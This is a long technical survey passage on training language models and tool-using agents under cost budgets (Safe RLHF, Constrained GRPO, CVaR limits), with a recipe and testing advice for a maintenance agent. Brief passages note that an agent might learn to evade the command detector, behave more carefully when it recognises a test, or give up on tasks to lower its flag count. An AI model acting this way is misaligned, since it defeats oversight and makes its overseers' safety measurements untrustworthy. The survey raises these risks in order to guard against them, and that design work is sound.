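In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, an early method for training chat models under a cost budget. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the chat model trains on the reward model's scores. Safe RLHF adds a cost model that scores how harmful a reply is. Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness at or below a threshold, and a multiplier sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness. Each reply counts as a complete task, so the budget applies to the average reply. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain that keeping every possible reply below the threshold would be hard with neural networks, so many researchers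 constrain the average instead.

A harm score of this kind can be negative for harmless replies, so with a threshold of zero, three replies at −1 offset one at +3. A count of flagged actions leaves less room for this, because it can't fall below zero and a clean task can therefore offset at most the budget, d.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to how Safe RLHF trains its cost model. The model is trained both on labels that mark each reply as safe or unsafe and on comparisons that rank pairs of replies by harmfulness. Twenty replies give 20 labels and 190 possible comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. The model may then give a safe reply an unsafe score merely because other safe replies ranked better. It also reacts to keywords. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, it gave an unsafe score to a reply that said this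 was impossible without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith.

Their remedy is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, using 2,500 examples that include harmless replies with alarming words. They tested it and the old cost model on 1,000 replies from a chat model trained with Safe RLHF. The old model passed 94 replies as safe, while the new classifier passed 786, of which human reviewers judged 714 safe. The old model had therefore flagged more than 600 replies that the reviewers considered safe. However, the new classifier also passed 72 replies that the reviewers judged unsafe, against 8 for the old model. A detector for commands needs the same kind of training examples, such as deleting a temporary folder, which looks dangerous but usually isn't. If the detector had an error rate like the old model's, false alarms alone would use up any reasonable budget.

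Pandit and colleagues also replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the threshold, the exact penalty described earlier. They object that the multiplier's guarantee covers only the average over training rounds, while their theorem covers a single policy. If rewards never exceed R in size, a penalty weight of at least R/ε keeps the average excess at or below ε. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a tolerated excess of 0.05, that means a weight of at least 20. They chose a moderate weight by experiment without using R, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the models they trained stay within a given excess. They acknowledge that their method, like Safe RLHF, limits the average harmfulness over prompts, not the harmfulness of each reply.

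Human judges compared the two methods on 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the new method won 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. Because Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together, this result doesn't show how much each change helped.

The other common complaint about Safe RLHF is its memory use, since it needs a reward model, a cost model and the chat model itself. Du and colleagues reduce the three to two with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The method relies on the fact that a DPO-trained model already contains the reward:

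reward of a reply = β log(probability after training / probability before) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Du and colleagues first train a model on helpfulness pairs. They then train a second model on harmfulness pairs and use the formula to calculate how helpful each reply is. The prompt term cancels when they compare two replies to the same prompt.

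This saves less for a budgeted agent than for a chat model. Updating the multiplier still requires measuring the current cost, which in theory means asking people to label fresh replies in every round. In practice, Du and colleagues either fixed the multiplier at a value from 1 to 4 or adapted it using Safe RLHF's published cost model. On Safe RLHF's own test set, all their versions scored below the model trained with Safe RLHF. On a test of truthfulness, they scored above every other method in the comparison. A tool-using agent needs a detector anyway, to count the flagged actions that the budget limits.

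### How a group of attempts replaces the critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) saves memory by dropping the critic. In the driving experiments of Girgis and colleagues, the critic for a comparison method was a second model with 3 billion parameters. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt by comparison with the others:

A = (R − mean of R in the group) / σ_R

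where σ_R is the standard deviation of the returns in the group. This score takes the place of the advantage in the training loop described earlier. It applies to the whole attempt, so if one command out of 200 is flagged, the other 199 get the same blame.

There are two natural ways to add a cost. The simpler one combines first, computing S = R − λC for each attempt and then normalising S within the group. The other normalises reward and cost separately and then combines them:

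A = Z_R − λ Z_C

where Z_R and Z_C are the normalised reward and cost. The two look almost identical in code, but Girgis and colleagues show that combining first gives

A = (σ_R / σ_S) Z_R − λ (σ_C / σ_S) Z_C

The denominator σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined score, and it changes with λ. Raising the penalty on one kind of flag therefore also changes the weight of the reward, and of any other cost, in the same group. Constrained GRPO avoids this by normalising the reward and each cost before combining them, since σ_R and σ_C don't depend on λ. It also makes the weights on reward and costs add up to one, which deliberately keeps some competition between them.

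### One group of four attempts

Suppose the agent attempts a task four times, succeeding twice and failing twice. In each pair, one attempt has no flagged actions and the other has two. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The costs, which count flagged actions, have a mean and standard deviation of 1. The table gives each attempt's score under two different weights on the cost.

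| Attempt | Combine first, λ = 0.5 | Combine first, λ = 2 | Normalise first, λ = 0.5 | Normalise first, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no flags | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Success, two flags | 0 | −0.73 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failure, no flags | 0 | 0.73 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Failure, two flags | −1.41 | −1.21 | −1.5 | −3 |

At λ = 0.5, the combined scores S are 1, 0, 0 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and success and flags each get a weight of 0.71. At λ = 2, the standard deviation is 2.06, the weight on flags is 0.97 and the weight on success is 0.24. Quadrupling λ therefore raises the weight on flags by only about a third and cuts the weight on success by two thirds. If the agent normalises success and flags separately before combining them, success keeps a weight of 1 and the weight on flags rises from 0.5 to 2, as intended.

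Within one group, dividing by σ_S shrinks the reward and the other costs by the same factor. Girgis and colleagues describe the problem as a change in the relative weights of the reward and the other constraints, which does not quite match their own formula. The weight of success changes from one group to another. At λ = 2, it is 0.24 in the group above and 1 in a group without any flags. The agent then learns how to do its job mainly from tasks where nothing risky came up.

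The effect is most extreme when the attempts in a group all succeed or all fail. The attempts then differ only in their flags, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so a λ of 0.001 discourages flagged actions as strongly as a λ of 10. An agent comfortably within its budget, with λ close to zero, is still pushed towards caution at full strength on its easiest and hardest tasks.

The order of combining and normalising changes how the multiplier λ affects training. Suppose the maintenance agent makes two fast attempts, each with a reward of 0.9 and three flags, and two careful ones, each with a reward of 0.6 and no flags. If it combines rewards and flags before normalising, the fast attempts score +1 whenever λ is below 0.1 and −1 whenever it is above, so raising λ has no effect until the scores suddenly reverse. If it normalises first, the fast attempts score 1 − λ, so the push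 towards fast attempts weakens gradually and reverses at λ = 1.

The switching point has moved from 0.1 to 1 because normalising changes the units. λ is no longer the reward deducted for each flagged action. To recover that figure, developers have to multiply λ by σ_R/σ_C, which is 0.15/1.5 = 0.1 in this group and will differ in others. Girgis and colleagues accept that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. Separate normalisation is also awkward for a budget on counts. If the two flagged attempts in the table had 20 flags each instead of two, their scores would be exactly the same, because σ_C would grow in proportion.

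A third option is to subtract the group averages and not divide at all:

A = (R − mean R) − λ(C − mean C)

Without the division, every flag keeps the same penalty, and changing one multiplier doesn't affect the weight of anything else. For the maintenance agent, the push towards the fast method is 0.15 − 1.5λ, which falls smoothly to zero when λ reaches the original penalty of 0.1. Some versions of GRPO already omit the division, but Girgis and colleagues didn't include this in their comparison. The disadvantage of omitting it is that someone has to choose the scales of reward and cost by hand.

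### What Constrained GRPO achieved

The gridworld has ten by ten squares, a fifth of them lava, with 1% limits on lava and low battery. Girgis and colleagues trained the agent on 512,000 runs with groups of eight and repeated the training five times. When they combined first, both rates dropped close to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they normalised first, the rates rose to the limits and the results varied less between repetitions. In a separate test with fixed penalties, a lava weight of just 0.01 almost eliminated lava visits when they combined first. The cancellation of λ probably explains this, since an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal and many groups differ only in how much lava the agent touched. With a looser battery limit of 10%, the agent that combined first often failed to reach its goal.

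The driving experiment used groups of 16 planned routes and required 99% compliance with three traffic rules. Normalising first produced the scores given earlier, 0.77 on ordinary scenes and 0.52 on harder ones, while combining first produced 0.74 and 0.44. The two methods differed most clearly on the rule about staying on the drivable area. With combining first, this rule's multiplier rose almost to its maximum, but compliance during training never reached 99%. With normalising first, compliance improved within about 1,000 updates. When collisions then became more frequent, the multiplier for collisions rose and the one for the drivable area fell.

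Neither version met the requirement on the test scenes. The cars stayed on the drivable area in 93% of ordinary scenes with the version that normalised first and in 89% with the version that combined first. The version that normalised first also made less progress along the route, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.87. Both versions did better than every set of fixed weights in the comparison, the best of which scored 0.62 on ordinary scenes and 0.39 on harder ones.

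In the mathematics experiment, the model was rewarded for short answers, and correctness was one of the constraints. This prevented the model from shortening its answers by giving up on hard problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems the model answered correctly.

| Model size | Required | Normalise first | Combine first | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 75 | 71.2 | 64.0 | 60.4 |
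| 3 billion | 90 | 80.2 | 75.1 | 64.2 |
| 7 billion | 95 | 88.7 | 73.1 | 89.1 |

Normalising first beat combining first at every model size, by up to 16 percentage points. All the models met their requirements on the training problems but missed them on the test problems, by 4 to 10 points with normalising first and by up to 26 points with the other two methods. The critic justified its memory use only for the largest model, where it did about as well as normalising first. Girgis and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs for the driving and mathematics figures, so the small differences may be noise.

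These results support normalising first, but none of the three experiments involved a rare cost. Girgis and colleagues also warn that one constraint the model can't meet may stall progress on all the others. Their weights add up to one, so the impossible constraint ends up with nearly all of it. If an agent has several classes of flags, it is worth checking each budget on its own before combining them.

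### When most groups contain no flagged action

Suppose 1% of attempts contain a flagged action. The chance that a group of eight contains none is 0.99⁸, or 92%. All eight attempts then have zero cost, so every cost score is zero and the group carries no information about how to avoid flags. Raising the multiplier doesn't help, because the scores it multiplies are zero. Larger groups help only slowly, since 85% of groups of 16 still have no flagged action, and it takes 69 attempts for an even chance of seeing at least one.

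In practice, flags tend to cluster on certain tasks, which leaves even more groups with no flags. Comparing the costs of successful attempts is also uninformative when a task requires exactly one flagged action, because those attempts all have the same cost.

In a training round with 64 groups of eight attempts, or 512 in total, a flag rate of 1% means that about five groups contain a flagged attempt. The other 59 groups train the agent only towards higher reward, and the multiplier's update depends on about five flagged attempts, give or take two. At a rate of 0.1%, 60% of rounds contain no flagged attempts. Once the agent rarely takes flagged actions, few attempts train it to avoid them, so they can gradually become frequent again.

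How serious this is depends on the agent. Roughly 10% of the Claude Code sessions mentioned earlier included a blocked action, and at that rate 43% of groups of eight sessions would contain none. But the 10% figure includes false alarms and omits anything the filter missed, so it is not the rate of destructive actions.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation partly offsets the rarity of flags. If one attempt in eight is flagged, the flagged attempt has a normalised cost of 2.65, compared with 1 if half of the attempts are flagged. Each rare flag therefore has a larger effect on the update, but groups without flags still provide no cost signal.

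One remedy is to train on more tasks where the risky shortcut is tempting, such as a full disk with an old backup on it. The multiplier update should then use costs from a separate sample of ordinary tasks. Otherwise the agent will appear over budget even when it would be within budget in normal use, and the multiplier will rise too far. Another option is to add a critic, which can learn from a flag on one task to expect a flag on a similar task, so it doesn't need a clean and a flagged attempt in the same group. It still needs enough flagged actions to learn from. On the harder driving scenes, the method with a critic scored slightly higher than Constrained GRPO, 0.54 against 0.52.

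### Graded costs in robot models

When cost varies by degree, the attempts in almost every group differ in cost, so training can compare them. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes training of this kind for robots. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Training takes place inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see, so bad movements cause no physical damage. A small network predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. Training compares groups of 16 attempts, normalises reward and cost separately, as in Constrained GRPO, and adjusts the multiplier on cost.

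The main test measured how often a robot arm finished its task without touching an obstacle. In the setting used for training, SafeDojo succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 45% for SafeVLA and 40% for training on task success alone. SafeVLA is a 2025 method that also trains robot models under a cost limit, but without a video model. With the obstacles in new places, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were nearly tied at just under 50%.

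In an experiment on a single task, safe success depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value. The robot succeeded safely in 38% of attempts when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2, and only 26% when it started at 0.6. Training could hardly correct a bad start, because it had only 20 to 100 updates and exceeding the budget by 0.1 moved the multiplier by only 0.005 per update. On the same task, fixing the multiplier at its starting value of 0.3 lowered safe success only from 48% to 46%, while removing the collision predictor lowered it to 38%. These figures are better evidence for having a separate safety signal than for adjusting the multiplier during training.

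The average predicted cost ended at 0.10, within the budget of 0.2, but in about 11% of attempts in the main test, the robot finished the task and hit an obstacle on the way. *SafeDojo* cautions that staying within the budget for predicted cost does not show that the robot meets the original limit in use.

For commands, the equivalent would be to set each command's cost to the detector's estimated probability of risk instead of 0 or 1. Separate normalisation then needs a minimum value for σ_C. Without one, a group whose costs range from 0.010 to 0.012 would affect the update as much as one whose costs range from 0 to 1, and the agent would learn from meaningless differences. With graded costs, the budget also no longer limits the number of flagged actions, because one hundred commands with a 1% risk each add up to the same cost as one certain violation.

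### Budgets on tokens and tool calls

Training under a budget is easier when the cost is something a program can count exactly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, limit the average number of tokens, the word fragments a model writes, in answers to mathematics problems. If L is the average length in a batch and B the budget, the multiplier changes by

η(L/B − 1)

and stays between zero and a cap. Dividing by the budget is a useful idea for flagged actions too. An agent at twice its budget then moves the multiplier by η whether the budget is 2,000 tokens or 0.1 flagged actions. With very small budgets, however, the ratio becomes noisy. If a batch should contain one flag, chance alone will often produce none or two.

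They found that charging for every token drove the model towards extremely short answers, so they charge each answer only for the part that exceeds the budget. They still update the multiplier using the plain average cost. This change makes little difference for budgets below one flagged action per task. With a budget of 0.1, a clean task is under the limit and any flagged task is far over it, so the gap between their charges shrinks only from 10 to 9 times the budget. If an agent avoids flags by giving up early, it needs a different remedy, such as a higher reward for finishing the task.

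Training one model with a budget of 2,000 tokens cut its average answer length on four test sets from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens, while its accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. A second model, with a budget of 1,500, went from 9,940 to 2,914 tokens and lost two percentage points of accuracy. Both models exceeded their budgets in testing, which shows that an average learned on one mix of tasks may not hold on another, even when tokens are counted exactly. The overrun doesn't prove that training failed, because the test problems differed from the training problems and the longest answers were to problems from a hard competition.

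Liu and colleagues get good results by combining reward and cost before normalising, although Girgis and colleagues advise against this order. Liu and colleagues have only one cost, and nearly every group contains answers of different lengths. Normalising before combining is probably more important when an agent has several budgets or its costs are rare.

The cap on the multiplier used to limit answer length shouldn't be applied to flagged actions without some thought. It is set low enough that a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, however long the correct one is. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, the cap is 1. Under the same rule, a finished job that wiped a live database would score higher than a failed job that did no damage.

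Of the experiments described so far, the one in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a budget on flagged tool calls. The researchers trained agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing Python code over many turns. Separate agents had budgets on tokens, turns or calls to outside programs. The call budget covered every executed call, risky or not. Each task had its own budget, and the agent could read how much was left before every turn.

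They compared eleven training objectives, all with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. Agents trained with a penalty for exceeding the budget were much more likely to succeed within it than agents trained on task success alone. A fixed score of −1 for any run over budget generally produced the best compliance. The objective that came closest on average to the best success rate at each budget combined a learned penalty weight for going over budget with a penalty for the size of the excess. Learning the weight was therefore useful but not clearly better than using a fixed penalty. However, their limits applied to single tasks, so the agent didn't have to find the right mixture of tasks that use little of the budget and tasks that use a lot, which is where fixed penalties have the most trouble.

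Lamb and colleagues also learn a separate multiplier for each budget size. With one shared multiplier, an agent could exceed tight budgets and make up for it by staying well under generous ones. The same could happen if a single average covers both routine maintenance and work on a live database, so each type of work should have its own budget and multiplier.

Showing the agent its remaining budget would help it plan when each task has its own limit. But it would also reveal which commands the detector flags, and the agent could use this to evade the detector. When the limit applies to the average across tasks, the agent doesn't need to see its remaining budget, so hiding it seems safer.

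### A recipe for a tool-using agent

The following recipe is a synthesis whose parts have not been tested together, though the studies above tested several of them separately, mostly on other kinds of cost. The example is the maintenance agent, with the budget calculated earlier of one flagged action per ten tasks (d = 0.1).

1. Build an isolated copy of the company's systems, with realistic files, services and permissions. Log every command the agent attempts and the detector's verdict on it. Keep the same version of the detector throughout, because an update would change the meaning of the count.
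2. Run the untrained agent on a few thousand ordinary tasks and have people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged commands. Then train a copy briefly on cost alone. If its rate of flagged actions stays above 0.1, improve the detector or change the budget before going further.
3. In each round, run 64 tasks with 16 attempts each. Take half of the tasks from the ordinary mix and half from a collection where risky shortcuts are tempting. At a rate of 0.1 and with at most one flag per attempt, about four in five groups from the ordinary mix should contain a flag. If flags cluster on a few tasks, the share will be lower.
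4. Score each attempt with (R − group mean)/s_R − λ(C − group mean)/s_C. Measure the typical standard deviations s_R and s_C once, before training, and then keep them fixed. This keeps the price the same in every group, and 20 flags still cost ten times as much as two. If some tasks have much larger rewards than others and training becomes unstable, switch to separate normalisation within each group, with a minimum value for σ_C.
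5. Charge each command only for the flags that come at or after it, since no command can cause an earlier flag. This reduces the blame on harmless steps in a long task.
6. Update the multiplier λ from the ordinary tasks only, using the relative excess (mean cost/d − 1) and a proportional term. These 512 attempts should contain about 51 flags, with a random error of at least 13%, so smooth the figure over several rounds. Try two or three starting values for λ in short runs before the main one.
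7. Plot the share of groups in which attempts differ in cost, along with the usual curves for return, cost and λ. If this share falls to a few per cent, the agent is learning almost nothing about flags, and it needs more risky tasks or a critic. Also plot how often the agent gives up, because abandoning tasks is an easy way to lower the count.
8. Save a copy of the agent every few rounds, since the last one may be over budget, and choose among the copies by measuring each one on ordinary tasks that it hasn't seen in training.

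If the budget were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the same 512 ordinary attempts would contain a flag only about every other round. Updating the multiplier with the same precision would require averaging over roughly 100 times as many attempts, and nearly all groups from the ordinary mix would contain no flags. The tempting tasks would then have to supply almost all of the training signal, and it would make sense to remove the most dangerous commands from the agent's options.

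## Testing whether the cap holds, and repairing the worst cases

A training log averages over all the policies the agent went through, but the developers will deploy only one of them. They have to test that policy separately to find out whether it stays within its budget. The same test shows how badly it behaves on its worst tasks, which a cap on the average does little to limit.

### Running the test

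The developers first freeze the policy for the test. They then run it on tasks that were not used in training, drawn from the same mix as its future work, and record the undiscounted total of flagged actions on each task. They keep tasks that crash, time out or end with the agent giving up, because leaving them out could hide the worst cases.

During testing, the agent should choose its actions the same way it will in use. Tetteh and Fleming tested robots by always taking the policy's average action, which removes the randomness. With a budget, this can give the wrong result. The maintenance agent's best policy uses the fast method in a third of its tasks, so its most likely choice is always the careful method. If the test always takes the most likely choice, it will show no flagged actions and a reward of 0.6, although the agent in use averages one flag per task and earns 0.7. For a language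 model, the test should use the deployed agent's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words.

The report should include four results: the average count of flagged actions, the share of tasks over budget, the average count in the worst 10% of tasks (the CVaR), and the return. Suppose the budget is 1 and one agent takes three flagged actions in a third of its tasks, while another takes thirty in one task out of thirty. Both average 1 flagged action per task. The first agent is over budget in 33% of tasks and the second in 3%, but the average in the worst 10% of tasks is 3 for the first and 10 for the second. The return is necessary because an agent that gives up on every task gets perfect scores on the other three measures.

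The developers should also record the count for each task, since nobody can recover the worst cases from an average. Tetteh and Fleming couldn't calculate the CVaR for some of their training runs because the logs contained only average costs.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose an agent completes n test tasks and none goes over the limit. The highest breach rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

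1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 tasks without a breach, the true breach rate could still be 3%, or 30,000 breaches in a million tasks. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks with no breaches, or about 4,700 with one. The developers should fix the number of tasks in advance, because restarting the count after each breach gives a weak agent many chances to pass.

Checking an average also takes a large test. If the maintenance agent averages 0.9 flagged actions in a test, its true average may still be above its budget of 1. With 100 tasks, the typical error in the measured average is 0.14, which is larger than the 0.1 gap between the result and the budget. It takes about 500 tasks to be 95% confident that an agent with this result is within budget.

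The worst-10% average is the least certain figure, because in a test of 100 tasks it rests on only ten of them. An agent that takes no flagged actions in 99% of its tasks and 200 in each of the other 1% has a true worst-10% average of 20, but 37% of 100-task tests would include none of the bad tasks and give a figure of zero. Even without such rare bad tasks, the estimate tends to be slightly low, because the formula for CVaR takes a minimum over a threshold t, and fitting t to a sample makes that minimum lower, on average, than the true one.

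When each task takes an hour of computing, running thousands of tests may be impractical. Testing risky kinds of work more often then helps, provided the results are weighted by how common each kind is. If 5% of real tasks involve a live database, 1,000 tests on such tasks without a breach put an upper bound of 0.3% on their breach rate, and of 0.015% on their contribution to the overall rate. The remaining 95% of tasks still need separate testing.

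None of this shows how another training run would turn out. If three runs from different random starting points, or seeds, all pass, it is still plausible that up to 63% of future runs would fail. With ten passes, the figure is 26%. Developers who deploy one policy can concentrate on testing that policy, but a claim about a training method requires several runs. Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe only if the worst-10% average is within budget for every seed. One of their methods averaged 10.7 on a walking robot, within the budget of 25, but failed this standard because the worst-10% average in one of its five runs was 28.3.

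### Results that look better than they are

Developers often save many copies of an agent and keep the best. Suppose they have 20 copies of the maintenance agent, all with a true average of 1.1, and test each on 100 tasks. The best-looking copy will typically average about 0.83 by luck alone. If the developers report that figure, an agent that is over budget will appear to be well within it. They should choose the copy using one set of tasks and measure it on a separate set.

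Figures from training can be wrong about the return as well as the cost. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's runs, a four-legged robot had a return of 2,715 about two thirds of the way through training, but −628 in the final test.

A test can also be too unlike real use. Live systems contain other people's work, unusual permissions and tools that fail halfway, and users ask for things no tester thought of. Testers can reasonably guard against this by repeating the test in several versions of the environment, such as one with a slow network or missing permissions, and reporting the worst result as well as the average.

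An agent built on a language model may also recognise a test, for example from placeholder names, a server without other users or a suspiciously convenient old backup. If the agent is more careful in situations that look like tests, the measured count will be too low, and a larger test of the same kind won't correct it. Developers can build test tasks from records of real work and check whether people can tell them from real tasks. They should also compare the test results with the first weeks of use. If the agent takes flagged actions much more often in use, the test figures can't be trusted, whatever the reason.

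### Worst cases in robot navigation

Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst-10% average for five standard training methods in three Safety-Gymnasium navigation environments, with a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode (task). Each result comes from one to four training runs, with 100 test episodes per run and a new layout each time. CPO solves for the limit in every update. FOCOPS also limits the average cost, and the other three methods add a multiplier to a standard algorithm.

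| Method | Environment | Return | Average cost | Worst 10% | Worst 10% ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with multiplier | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| TRPO with multiplier | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO with multiplier | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO with multiplier | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
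| SAC with multiplier | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| TRPO with multiplier | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

CPO is the only method in the table whose average cost, 19, met the limit. The worst 10% of its episodes accounted for about three quarters of its total cost, while the other 90% averaged less than 6. A test of the average alone would have passed this agent, even though it had hardly learned to reach its goals.

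The other eight rows are weaker evidence that an average can hide a dangerous tail, because their averages were also over budget, at about two to three and a half times the limit. Short training probably explains part of this. Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million steps, while Spoor and colleagues trained for 35 million and came within 2% of the same budget on PointGoal1. But longer training does not always bring CPO within budget. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, trained it for 10 million steps in two navigation environments, and it failed to meet the limit on average cost in both.

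A fourth environment, in which the robot has to push a box, gives a clearer example. SAC with a multiplier had an average cost of 8, a third of the budget, and a worst-10% average of 76. A newer method had an average of 20 and a worst-10% average of 204, which is 10.2 times as high. The worst tenth of episodes can't cost more than all episodes combined, so the true ratio can be at most ten, and the excess must come from rounding. Practically all of the newer method's cost therefore fell in its ten worst episodes. Neither agent learned to push the box.

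### Lower budgets and prices based on the worst tasks

The simplest repair is to train with a lower budget than the real one. The worst-10% average can be at most ten times the overall average, so keeping the overall average at 2.5 guarantees a worst-10% average of at most 25. For the maintenance agent, a training budget of 0.1 allows one fast task in thirty, which is the best policy under a CVaR limit of 1. In other cases the lower budget can be far stricter than necessary. An agent that takes exactly 25 flagged actions in every task already meets a worst-10% limit of 25, but a budget of 2.5 would rule it out.

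Another repair changes how training adjusts the price. The multiplier then follows the worst tasks instead of the average:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost of the worst 10% of recent tasks − d))

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) applies this rule to the actual costs of recent episodes, so errors in a critic's predictions can't distort the penalty. The maintenance agent's penalty would keep rising until fast tasks were down to one in thirty. If training changes only this rule, however, the penalty is the same for every flagged action, whether in a quiet task or a disastrous one. The worst cases then improve only because flagged actions become rarer everywhere.

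Tetteh and Fleming tested a version that used only the ten most recent episodes. The worst 10% of ten episodes is a single episode, so the penalty depended heavily on chance. A window of several hundred episodes would make the penalty steadier but slower to reflect changes in the policy.

### Predicting the whole range of costs

Training can target the worst cases more precisely by using a critic that predicts the range of possible costs instead of only the average. Suppose one command always leads to one flagged action, and another leads to ten flagged actions one time in ten and otherwise to none. Both have an average cost of 1, so an ordinary cost critic rates them equally. In the worst 10% of outcomes, the first command has a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 10.

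In 2021, Yang, Simão and colleagues, in *WCSAC*, used this idea to limit the CVaR. The name stands for worst-case soft actor-critic, and the method builds on SAC. One version assumes that costs follow a bell curve and predicts their mean and standard deviation. For the worst 10%, it then uses

mean + 1.75 × standard deviation

The formula fails when some tasks have very low costs and the rest have very high ones. In the earlier example of 90 clean tasks and ten that cost 100 each, it gives 10 + 1.75 × 30, or about 63, instead of 100.

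A quantile critic avoids the bell-curve assumption by predicting several points of the cost distribution, such as the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. During training, an outcome above that prediction pushes it up nine times as hard as an outcome below pushes it down, so the prediction settles where about one outcome in ten is higher. Averaging the highest predicted points gives an estimate of the CVaR, and training penalises the agent based on that estimate instead of the average cost.

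*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) compared the bell-curve and quantile critics in a small game about spies. On each mission, a spy gathers information and leaves traces, which count as cost. In one version, spies who gather too little retire after five missions instead of a hundred, so the total cost tends to be either low or high. With a limit on cost in the worst 10% of episodes, the bell-curve critic exceeded the limit and the quantile critic stayed within it. Each final policy was tested on 10,000 episodes, so the worst 10% contained 1,000 episodes, instead of the ten that a 100-episode test would give. Stricter limits lowered the return with both critics, and at the strictest settings even the quantile critic left part of its allowed cost unused.

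Errors in the critic matter more for the worst cases than for the average. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the estimated worst-10% average can be wrong by up to δ/√0.1, about 3.2δ. With a budget of 25 and an error of 5, an agent that appears to meet the CVaR limit has a true worst-10% average of at most about 41. If the agent only appears to keep its overall average within the budget, the bound on its true worst-10% average is 300.

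Tetteh and Fleming also note a mismatch between the critic, which predicts the discounted cost still to come from a given situation, and the limit, which is tested on the total over the whole episode. If an agent has already taken twenty flagged actions, the task is probably one of its worst, and each further one adds to the worst-10% average, whereas a flagged action in a task that has been clean so far may add nothing. The best policy can therefore depend on what has already happened, which is one of the difficulties described in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025). The paper recommends training a separate policy for each level of caution, because the usual method may be unable to produce a single policy that covers all levels.

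### Charging only for the excess

The formula for CVaR also allows a repair without a quantile critic. The developers choose a threshold t, charge each task only for the flagged actions above t, and require

E[max(C − t, 0)] ≤ 0.1 × (d − t)

Any policy that meets this condition has a worst-10% average of at most d, because that average, the CVaR, is the minimum over all thresholds t. With d = 5 and t = 2, the average excess must be at most 0.3. If the agent knows its running count, the condition is an ordinary budget on a different cost, so the usual multiplier works. The developers can then move t towards the count that 90% of tasks stay below, where the condition is least restrictive.

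Lee and colleagues prove a related result for their per-step version of CVaR. For a fixed threshold, there is no duality gap if some policy is strictly within the limit. The whole problem can be solved with multipliers if that condition holds for a range of thresholds around the best one. They leave open whether the gap is zero without this assumption. For limits on the total over an episode, they write that earlier work had not established any meaningful link between the original problem and the version with multipliers.

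Penalising a language-model agent only for the excess over the threshold fits well with training that scores whole attempts, but it makes useful examples even rarer. If only one task in ten exceeds the threshold, the other nine contribute nothing to the cost signal, even when they contain flagged actions.

### What the repairs achieved

Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of repairs on navigation. The first two were the penalty based on the worst episodes and the quantile critic. The third, feasibility gating, uses a critic that predicts whether a violation lies ahead. The agent pursues its goal where the critic predicts no violation, and elsewhere it only tries to avoid violations. The fourth let the agent see how much of its budget remained.

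None of the 17 settings tested on PointGoal1, including one without a constraint for comparison, brought the worst-10% average down to 25. As the penalties grew stronger, the return fell towards zero, but the worst-10% average stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, two of the families did no better, with returns near zero and worst-10% averages between 200 and 420.

It is surprising that the agents were so bad at both the task and avoiding hazards. On PointGoal1, the robot starts outside the hazards and they don't move, so it can avoid all cost by standing still. An agent that does no useful work and still spends hundreds of steps in hazards hasn't found even this simple solution. The result therefore seems to me to reflect these training runs more than what is possible in the environment.

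The robots that had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit did much better. The table shows the return followed by the worst-10% average, again with a budget of 25. OQ-SAC is Tetteh and Fleming's method, which uses quantile critics and favours trying promising but uncertain actions during training.

| Environment | OQ-SAC | SAC with multiplier | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 at 0 | 3,255 at 597 | 2,756 at 0 |
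| Ant | 2,656 at 0.9 | 2,909 at 6.1 | −683 at 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 at 10.7 | 1,273 at 6.8 | 481 at 34.3 |
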